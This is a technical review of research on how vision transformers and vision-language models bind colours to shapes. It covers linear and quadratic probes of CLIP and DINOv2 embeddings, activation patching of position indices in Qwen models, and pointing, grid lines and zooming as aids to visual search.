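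It is less certain that the summary token holds under half of the binding information, because 48.5 percent is a minimum. The deep network did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, which suggests there wasn't much more to find, but a different probe or more training images might recover more.

The result for the spatial tokens may look more impressive than it is. The image's pixels already contain all 39.9 bits, and no later layer can add to them. The objects in these images don't overlap, so each token only has to describe its own part of the picture. The probe then gives most weight to the tokens that matter for one type of object. When that object was present, the highest weight nearly always fell on its patch. The result does show that the network keeps the local pairings in a form that a simple probe can read.

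Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain why averaging the spatial tokens into a single embedding loses binding information. If changing the target affects 4 of 576 tokens, the average changes by only about 0.7 percent as much as those tokens do. Every distractor that moves or changes also shifts the average. In their displays, these irrelevant changes varied the single embeddings 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did. For the probe that could select tokens, the ratio was about 0.3.

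Probes did worse on photographs, where Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested them on the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and lower animals in a picture. The probe that could select tokens got both colours right for 17 percent of pairs, compared with about 4 percent for single embeddings. Even a probe given the tokens from the correct region reached only 33 percent, so finding the right object was only part of the difficulty.

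Huang and colleagues also compared different kinds of image, using the summary token together with the average of the spatial tokens. When they lowered the camera in a computer-generated scene, so that objects hid more of one another, the share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7 to 45.0 percent. Raising the image resolution for one model from 224 to 336 pixels per side increased its share on the coloured shapes from 47.7 to 56.4 percent. For photographs, the shares were 40 to 47 percent, but these estimates are rougher because Huang and colleagues had to assume that objects appear independently of one another.

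### Two objects in CLIP's embeddings

CLIP, the model Huang and colleagues tested, converts an image and a caption into separate embeddings and scores how well they match by the angle between them. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave it images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56 percent of the time for computer-generated solids and 50 to 51 percent for two sets of animal pictures. Guessing would give 50 percent.

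This could mean that the image embedding lacks the pairings, or that it has them in a form that the caption embedding doesn't match. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone. One probe predicted the colour of the cube in any image with a cube, another did the same for spheres, and so on. With eight possible colours, the probes were right 96 percent of the time on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Probes trained on the caption embeddings were right every time.

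A feature list could not have produced this result. The two solids had the same colour in one eighth of the possible scenes. A probe that could read the colours but not which object had which would be right in all of those scenes and half of the others, or 56 percent of the time. In the second set of animal pictures, the colours always differed, so such a probe would be right half the time. The actual probes reached 95 percent.

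Koishigarina and colleagues ran a similar check by training a network to identify which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes scored 66 percent on its image embeddings and 85 percent on its caption embeddings. A pure feature list allows only 56 percent, so the network probably kept some binding information that its training didn't require. This makes it a stricter comparison than a feature list, and CLIP's image embeddings still did much better.

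To repair the matching, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied each caption embedding by a single matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. With the matrix, accuracy on new pairs of solids was 95 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original model in the same experiment. Multiplying by a matrix can't add information to an embedding, so this is strong evidence that the pairings were already in both the image and caption embeddings. The gains on photographs were smaller. On a set of captions with swapped words, for example, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent. The adjusted model also became slightly worse at naming single objects.

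### Conjunction search from a single embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues then used the search displays that Campbell and colleagues had designed. For each set size from 5 to 50, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The classifiers were over 80 percent accurate with up to 35 objects. Matching the images to captions was no more accurate than chance, and neither were classifiers trained on an untrained network's embeddings.

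Koishigarina and colleagues took this as evidence of binding because adding a red sphere to such a display adds no new feature. But it changes the feature counts, so the counting shortcut works here too. If the embedding held estimates of these totals with a typical error of 2.4 percent, a classifier could reach 80 percent accuracy with 35 objects without any binding. They also describe the target as an "extra" object. If they added it to a full set of distractors, the total number of objects would be another clue, since each classifier saw only one set size.

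The experiment doesn't show whether CLIP's embeddings estimate totals that precisely. But when Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested pairs of crowded images with matched totals, classifiers using one embedding from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, did little better than chance. The search result is therefore much weaker evidence of binding than the result with two objects. Training the same classifiers on displays with matched totals would show how much of the search result depends on counting. The experiment also tested each classifier on only 100 images, so an accuracy of 80 percent could be off by about 8 points.

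### Why linear probes succeed in one study and almost fail in the other

Linear probes found the pairings in CLIP's embeddings almost perfectly but found hardly any in DINOv2's summary token. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Koishigarina and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP | DINOv2-Large |
| Objects per image | 2 | 18 |
| What the probes had to report | The colour of one shape known to be present | Which of 64 types of object were present |
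| Bits that a perfect feature list leaves unresolved | 0.9 | 32.9 |

The choice of model explains little. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes on smaller versions of CLIP and DINOv2, using images of two flat shapes. The probes ranked both objects above every absent one for 99 percent of images with CLIP and 97 percent with DINOv2.

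The number of objects matters much more. As Koishigarina and colleagues increased it from two to ten, the accuracy of their image probes fell from about 90 to about 60 percent. Stricter scoring could explain part of this decline, because a crowded image can have several cubes and the probe had to get all their colours right.

The last row of the table shows how different the tasks were. With two solids of different colours, a feature list leaves two possible pairings, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The solids differed in colour in seven eighths of the scenes, so the average is 0.875 bits. Huang and colleagues' linear probes recovered between 0.3 and 3.1 bits beyond features, depending on the correction. This is about as much as the two-object task required but a small fraction of 32.9 bits. The two results are therefore compatible. A linear probe can read a few pairings from a single embedding,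 but most of what the embedding holds about a crowded scene needs a more complex probe.

### Scene embeddings as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues explain why linear probes work. They averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing a given object, such as a red cube, and used these averages to reconstruct the embeddings of scenes with two objects. For CLIP's image embeddings of coloured animals, the sum of two object averages accounted for 84 percent of the variation between scenes, compared with 71 percent for a sum of averages for the separate features.

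Suppose the embedding of a red square is the sum of a "red" part, a "square" part and a remainder specific to that combination. In the standard pair of pictures, the colour and shape parts add up to the same total, so only the remainders differ. To test whether probes could work from the remainders alone, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature averages from each embedding and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 94 to 5 percent at recognising features, but only from 96 to 85 percent at recognising whole objects.

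This may also explain why linear probes have trouble with 18 objects. Each remainder makes up a smaller part of the embedding as more objects share it, and the embedding's departures from a simple sum can obscure it. This is an extrapolation, because Uselis and colleagues tested scenes of two and three objects, but they did find interference when two objects shared a feature. They could usually turn one scene's embedding into another's by subtracting one object's average and adding another's. For CLIP, the edited embedding was closest to the intended scene every time when the two solids had different colours and shapes, but only 38 percent of the time when they shared a feature.

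Probes of an untrained network's image embeddings recognised both animals in 71 percent of scenes, compared with 96 percent for CLIP. The animals appeared in only a few positions, and random weights can preserve enough information about such regular images for a probe to learn to recognise the animals. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to bind features unless an untrained version does much worse.

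Uselis and colleagues also asked whether CLIP's object codes follow a general rule. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' features, then tested them on scenes containing only colour–object combinations missing from training. A probe could usually read the correct features from the predicted embeddings, but identified the correct objects at most about 20 percent of the time. Knowing CLIP's codes for a red square, a red circle and a blue square is therefore little help in predicting its code for a blue circle.

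They suggest this is why CLIP's captions and images don't match. If each half of the model has its own arbitrary code for every combination, nothing ensures that the two codes agree on a combination that was rare in training. The repaired matching is consistent with this explanation, because Koishigarina and colleagues held back pairs of objects for the test, not individual objects. The matrix could therefore learn about the red cube from scenes in which it appeared with something else.

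This limitation is avoidable. Uselis and colleagues trained about 500 small transformers from scratch on scenes of up to two objects, most of them given as lists of features rather than images. With enough variety in training, the models recognised objects that were not in their training data. When there were 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. When there were 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training increased from 30 to 40 percent. A simple formula that multiplies feature codes together could predict the embeddings of the models that generalised best, but not those of CLIP and DINOv2.

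This result may not contradict the evidence that DINOv2's summary token has a reusable quadratic structure, because the two studies tested different things. Huang and colleagues read objects from an embedding, using probes trained on all 64 types, while Uselis and colleagues predicted the embedding itself for types left out of their networks' training. Researchers could test whether the findings disagree by training the probe with shared weights on some of the 64 types and checking whether it can detect the others.

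### Which patches belong together

These probes test for colours and shapes, but a network also has to determine which parts of an image belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two patches of a photograph came from the same object. The best probe was again quadratic, multiplying numbers from one patch's embedding by numbers from the other's, much as attention compares a query with a key.

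Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The table shows how many of the remaining errors the probes removed.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent embeddings for altered versions of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the object in an image | 84.2% | 42% |
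| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

In DINOv2-Large, accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. In Li and colleagues' example image of three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers distinguished one car from another, whereas later layers increasingly grouped the cars together. A probe of the final layer alone could therefore miss information that was available in earlier layers.

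Patches of one object are usually close together and often look alike, so the probe might rely only on proximity and similarity. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested this with images of two identical blobs a few pixels apart, which colour and texture cannot distinguish. Probes of seven vision transformers were 90 to 99 percent accurate, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. When they rotated the patches or shuffled them within an object, accuracy fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The networks' embeddings therefore seem to reflect whether an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next, a cue that Gestalt psychologists identified in human vision in the early twentieth century.

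The probes were trained only on intact blobs, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from testing them on unfamiliar images. They were still over 80 percent accurate with scrambled patches, so continuity is only one of the cues. Tartaglini and Lepori also found individual attention operations, mostly in the first four layers, that responded to continuous outlines. Disabling the five strongest often lowered the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, though the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

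MAE had the highest accuracy on the blobs, 99 percent, although it had been the weakest on photographs. Li and colleagues had concluded that binding depends on the training objective, but this result suggests that it also depends on the kind of image. Neither experiment tests whether a network binds colour to shape. A network could correctly group all the patches of a square without passing on the information that the square is red.

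### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Li and colleagues looked for signs that DINOv2 uses its binding information. The network's attention between two patches correlated only weakly with the probe's score for them (about 0.16 to 0.20). When they shuffled the part of the embeddings that the probe relied on, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. This suggests that the binding information is useful, but shuffling could also have damaged other information in the same part of the embeddings. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

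Huang and colleagues state a similar limit on their measure. A probe shows what a classifier trained for the purpose can extract, but the rest of the model may not extract the same thing. In CLIP, for example, the image embeddings distinguished the two pairings, but caption matching hardly did. The attention probe of the spatial tokens raises the same issue, because it learned where to look for each type of object, and a language model that receives the same tokens has to do this itself.

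A model's answers can be much less accurate than a probe of its embeddings. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on a different task, giving it two images with the same four shapes in different places and asking which shape in the second image matched a marked one in the first. The model was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A linear probe was right 64 percent of the time using the embedding from which the model produces its answer. Adjusting the model's answers for any preference for particular letters did not close the gap.

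Zhang then removed the part of the embedding that the probe had used, and in other trials made it two or four times stronger. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The probe had detected information about the correct answer that the model was not using to choose its own answer.

A second task required matching corresponding parts of different objects, such as two animals' ears. Here the information was lost earlier, since probes detected it in the tokens for the relevant parts of the images but not in the embedding that produced the answer. Retraining 0.02 percent of the model's parameters, in the attention operations that compare the two images, improved accuracy by 25 to 28 points. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a related gap in vision-language models, where probes detected parts of a solution more easily than they predicted whether the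 model's final answer would be correct.

These tasks show why a high probe score doesn't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. None of them required a model to pair colours with shapes, though, so binding errors may not arise in the same way. A stronger test would be to change the pairing recorded in a model's embeddings, for example by swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle, and check whether the model then reports a blue square and a red circle.

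## Binding by location and by attending to one object at a time

Researchers can test whether a model uses the pairings that probes detect by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, did this with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, and Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, extended the work to seven models. The models looked up an object's features by its location, and editing the location codes could make them report another object's colour.

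### How a causal intervention works

The basic method is called *activation patching*. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and lets the second run finish. If the state carries the information the researcher suspects, the answer should change in a specific way.

Suppose a picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "This image contains a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue circle". It should give the same answer for a second picture in which the two objects have swapped places. If the model's state at the words "red square" records the square's location, it records "left" for the first picture and "right" for the second. Copying the state from the second run into the first should then make the model treat the object on the right as already described and answer "red".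 If the state records only the features red and square, copying it should change nothing, because those features are the same in both runs.

Assouel and colleagues patched individual *attention heads*, the separate attention operations that a transformer runs side by side in each layer. Before a model answers, it gives every possible next word a score. They measured how far the patch moved the scores towards the predicted wrong answer:

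effect = (red − blue, with the patch) − (red − blue, without it)

If blue scores 8 and red 3 without the patch, and blue scores 5 and red 7 with it, the effect is (7 − 5) − (3 − 8) = 7. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference between the two scores.

### Looking up features by location

Assouel and colleagues call the location code a *position ID*, or position index. They found three groups of heads that use it, each with its own test. The table shows the tests applied to the red square and blue circle.

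| Heads | Second picture | Where the patch goes | Predicted answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ID retrieval* heads find the index of an object named in the prompt | The objects change places | The words "red square" | Red | 12–16 |
| *ID selection* heads choose the index of the object to describe next | The objects change places | The last word of the prompt | Red | 18–19 |
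| *Feature retrieval* heads use that index to look up the features | A green star replaces the blue circle | The last word of the prompt | Green | 20–27 |

A comparison of embeddings gave a similar order. At the last word of the prompt, the embeddings mainly reflected the next object's location in layers 18 to 21 and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26. The model therefore seems to locate the next object before it retrieves its colour and shape.

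This resembles feature integration theory, in which attention selects a location and then retrieves the features there. It also resembles the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's proposal that human vision keeps indices that pick out objects without describing them.

An object's index can depend on where it is relative to other objects, not only on where it is in the image. Assouel and colleagues moved a two-by-two group of objects around a three-by-three grid so that one object always stayed in the centre. In the Qwen models, that object's index depended mostly on its place within the group, such as lower right. This was less clear in the LLaVA models.

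### Making a model report the wrong colour

The most direct test changes which object an index leads to. In the 2025 experiment, Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL four objects, each with its own colour and shape, and asked for the colour of one shape. They estimated the average difference between the keys of objects at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. This swapped the position indices without changing the picture.

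If the model finds the square's index and then looks for patches with that index, it should now report the other object's colour. Editing layers 21 to 28, where most of the feature retrieval heads are, produced this answer 93 to 99 percent of the time. Editing only the earlier layers, or all the layers, was much less effective.

Here the researchers caused a binding error on purpose. They made the model report the colour of another object in the picture, and they chose that colour in advance. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the location code than a probe's accuracy is.

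Assouel and colleagues got similar results from other models in 2026. They made the edit before the models applied their built-in position codes to the keys, so it did not work by altering those codes. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, editing any of the three steps redirected the models to the other animal more than 79 percent of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of many settings for edit strength and number of heads.

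These experiments explain how a language model finds the right patches, but not how the features got into those patches. Each object was separate from the others and covered whole patches, so its colour and shape were already in the same place. The displays also had few objects, mostly two to nine and at most 16. It is unclear whether the indices would stay distinct in a display of 50 scattered letters.

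### How much of the error comes from location

Position indices were weaker in displays where objects shared features, and models also made more mistakes on these displays. To test whether the weak indices caused the mistakes, Assouel and colleagues ran models on these displays and patched in the average location state from displays with more distinct objects. The patched state corresponded to the position of the object the model had to describe.

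| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with patch | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 69% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 51% | 62% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 41% | 52% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 28% | 32% | 11% |

The patch helped every model, so weak location codes probably cause some of the errors. But the patch also gives the model the correct object's location, which would help regardless of why the model had failed to find it. At least 45 percent of the gap remained in every case. Some of the remaining errors could arise when the model retrieves the features, or the average state may be too imprecise to correct the location fully.

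I'm also not sure "binding error" is the best name for these mistakes. The displays with shared features already contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so a model that mixes up two features will usually repeat an object the prompt has already named. The mistakes may come as much from losing track of which objects are left as from pairing their features incorrectly.

### Pointing to one object at a time

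A model can also write down locations as it works. Molmo-7B is an open vision-language model trained to *point*, which means writing an object's coordinates as text. To count the people in a photograph, for instance, it writes a pair of coordinates for each person before giving the total.

Haputhanthri and colleagues measured where Molmo attended as it wrote each pair. They kept only the patches that received over 90 percent of the maximum attention and calculated their centre. In layer 19, this centre closely matched the coordinates in the text. The match is informative because Molmo's developers trained it on written answers but gave it no training targets for where to attend.

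The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one point with the pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the other point's coordinates, and the effect was again strongest in layer 19. A small set of heads, which they named *search heads*, produced most of the effect. They also found search heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Preventing even a few of these from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has ID selection heads, so it should be possible to check whether the two sets overlap.

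Swapping attention patterns also shows how the model moves from object to object. Suppose it normally counts six objects in order from 1 to 6, and the researchers change the steps for objects 2 and 4. The table applies the patterns they describe to this example.

| Change | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Object 2's step gets the attention pattern for object 4 | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Object 4's step gets the attention pattern for object 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
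| The two steps exchange patterns | 1, 4, 5, 2, then on from 5 |

The first row shows that the model follows a fixed order, since it continues from object 4 and never returns to objects 2 and 3. The second row shows that it does more than move to the next object in line, since otherwise it would go from the repeated object 2 back to object 3.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a record of the objects it has counted. The results would also fit a simpler record, of only the farthest point the model has reached. A full list of counted objects should have let it notice that it had skipped 2 and 3. The model might not need to store even that point internally, since the text it has written contains all the earlier coordinates.

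Other models also have a preferred order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, it always went from left to right along the top row and then the bottom row. With irregular arrangements, it followed this order less consistently.

### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing improves search by comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained on the same kind of display. One version learned to answer directly, in a single pass. The pointing version learned to write each letter's coordinates, then its shape and colour, and to stop with "True" as soon as it reached the target.

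Both versions were nearly perfect on displays with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were 2 to 50 copies of the target.

The training format helps explain this, because the pointing version learned to search serially and stop at the first target. Extra targets therefore shorten the search without requiring a new method. If the targets are in random places, the model describes an average of (50 + 1)/(*k* + 1) letters before it stops, where *k* is the number of targets. That is 25.5 letters for one target, 4.6 for ten and one when every letter is a target.

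The counting experiment gave a similar result. The models were trained on images with up to ten objects and tested on images with 11 to 15. The version that pointed to each object generalised well, while the accuracy of the version that answered directly fell to zero for the larger numbers. This gap may exaggerate the difference in visual ability, because the direct version had never given an answer above ten in training. The pointing version numbered each object as it went, so it could read the total from its last label.

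With photographs, both versions had trouble even with numbers they had trained on, but pointing still generalised better to larger ones.

The pointing version also got much more information during training. For a display with no target, its example answer listed the position, colour and shape of all 50 letters, whereas the direct version's was only "False". Haputhanthri and colleagues trained other versions on the counting task. One wrote the same descriptions with dots in place of the coordinates, and another wrote each description before the coordinates. Neither did as well as the version that wrote the coordinates first, so the extra labels can't explain the whole advantage. A consistent order also helped, since a version that pointed to objects in random order did no better than the original.

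### Whether pointing solves the binding problem

Haputhanthri and colleagues show that pointing helps small models search and count beyond their training examples. After training, Qwen's attention to the target also rose, and its attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target fell sharply, as we would expect if pointing reduces interference between objects. They go further and conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors.

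The accuracy results are less direct evidence about binding. All the search displays listed for the generalisation test have at least one target, so "True" is always the right answer. If the model described a red L as green and stopped there, it would still score as correct. Counting doesn't test the pairing of colours and shapes either, because a model can count every object correctly while getting all their colours wrong. Checking each written description against the object at those coordinates would measure binding errors directly.

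It is also unclear how widely the method would work. The researchers generated the example answers by computer for each task, which is easy for coloured letters but much harder for the range of questions people ask about photographs. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without worked examples, might be a more general way to teach models to attend to objects one at a time.

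The trained models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may not need this help. Opus and GPT-5.5 were nearly always right in Wick's conjunction searches without being told to point.

### Drawing lines on the image

Changing the picture can also encourage an orderly search, with no training and only one query. Izadi and colleagues drew horizontal lines that divided each image into four numbered rows for the model to scan in order. The table shows average scores for displays of 20 to 50 objects, using the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without a target.

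| Model | Flat, original | Flat, with lines | 3D, original | 3D, with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The lines helped GPT-4o and Claude most on the flat displays of L's and T's, where both models had the most trouble. With 40 objects, Claude's score rose from 0.18 to 0.59. Llama 4 hardly improved on these displays, so the method depends on the model already being able to do some of the task.

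Izadi and colleagues think the lines help because each row has fewer objects that can interfere with one another. Campbell and colleagues split a scene into separate images for a similar reason. But the lines might also help a model keep track of which letters it has described. Both the original and new prompts asked for a description of every letter, and a model describing 50 letters without lines can easily skip the target.

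The scores don't show which of these explanations is correct. For example, if GPT-4o was right on 95 percent of target-absent displays throughout, its improvement from 0.48 to 0.73 would mean that it found 59 percent of the targets instead of 32 percent. It could have found more targets because it skipped or misread fewer letters, rather than because it exchanged their colours less often.

Further tests with GPT-4o suggest that the lines do more than reduce interference. On flat search displays, vertical lines gave a score of 0.76 and a full grid 0.72, so the direction of the lines hardly mattered. Numbering the rows did matter for counting, where accuracy was 17 percent with the original images, 19 percent with unnumbered rows and 32 percent with numbered rows. The unnumbered lines divided the objects in the same way, so the numbers must have helped for another reason, probably by giving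 the model an order to follow.

Telling GPT-4o to divide the image into four imaginary rows worked less well than drawing the lines. Every object in that experiment was a coloured square, so the improvement couldn't have come from pairing colours with shapes more accurately.

### Cropping and zooming

While reasoning, many newer systems can choose a region of an image, receive an enlarged crop of it, and then either answer or choose another region. A crop with just one object might prevent binding errors, because it contains no other object whose colour the system could assign to that one by mistake.

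But a crop also shows the object in more detail. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected questions that a model answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly after zooming in on the right region. They tried several smaller changes on the same questions and compared each with the same change to a random region. The ranges below cover the three models on two sets of questions about objects.

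| Change | Errors fixed, correct region | Errors fixed, random region |
|---|---|---|
| Cover everything outside the region | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Add a crop with no enlargement | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Add an enlarged crop made from pixels the model had already received | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Covering the rest of the image, which removes the other objects, fixed far fewer errors than enlarging the region. Most of the benefit of zooming seems to come from spreading the same pixels over more tokens, so a model that does better after zooming may have had trouble with small details rather than with binding. The questions were about photographs, though, and isolating an object might help more in a display full of distractors that share its features.

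Ge and colleagues also gave the models the correct region, which a model normally has to find for itself. *ViRA* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B zoomed in at least once on 99 percent of the images in one benchmark, but its last crop included the relevant object only 63 percent of the time. *ZoomLynx* (2026) describes training a model to try again after a bad crop, or to stop when the image doesn't contain the answer. *PixelEyes* (2026) points out that even when a model crops the target, it can still fail to recognise it.

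These systems are mostly tested on a different kind of search from the one psychologists use. *PixelEyes* tests targets that cover an average of 0.07 percent of a very large image. Their size makes them hard to see, but the test doesn't require distractors with the same features. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) notes that most benchmark images have a single region to find. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a search experiment by asking models to rank the places they would check for a target, but it uses scenes rather than conjunction displays. Zhang and colleagues used conjunction displays but left out zooming tools to measure what the models could do without them.

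Conjunction search would also require much more zooming than these systems usually do. In a display of 256 items, neither the target's colour nor its shape alone shows where to look first. If each crop holds 16 items, a model needs 16 crops to be sure the target is absent and an average of 8.5 to find it if it is present. In *ViRA*'s tests, Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 1.8 zooms per image.
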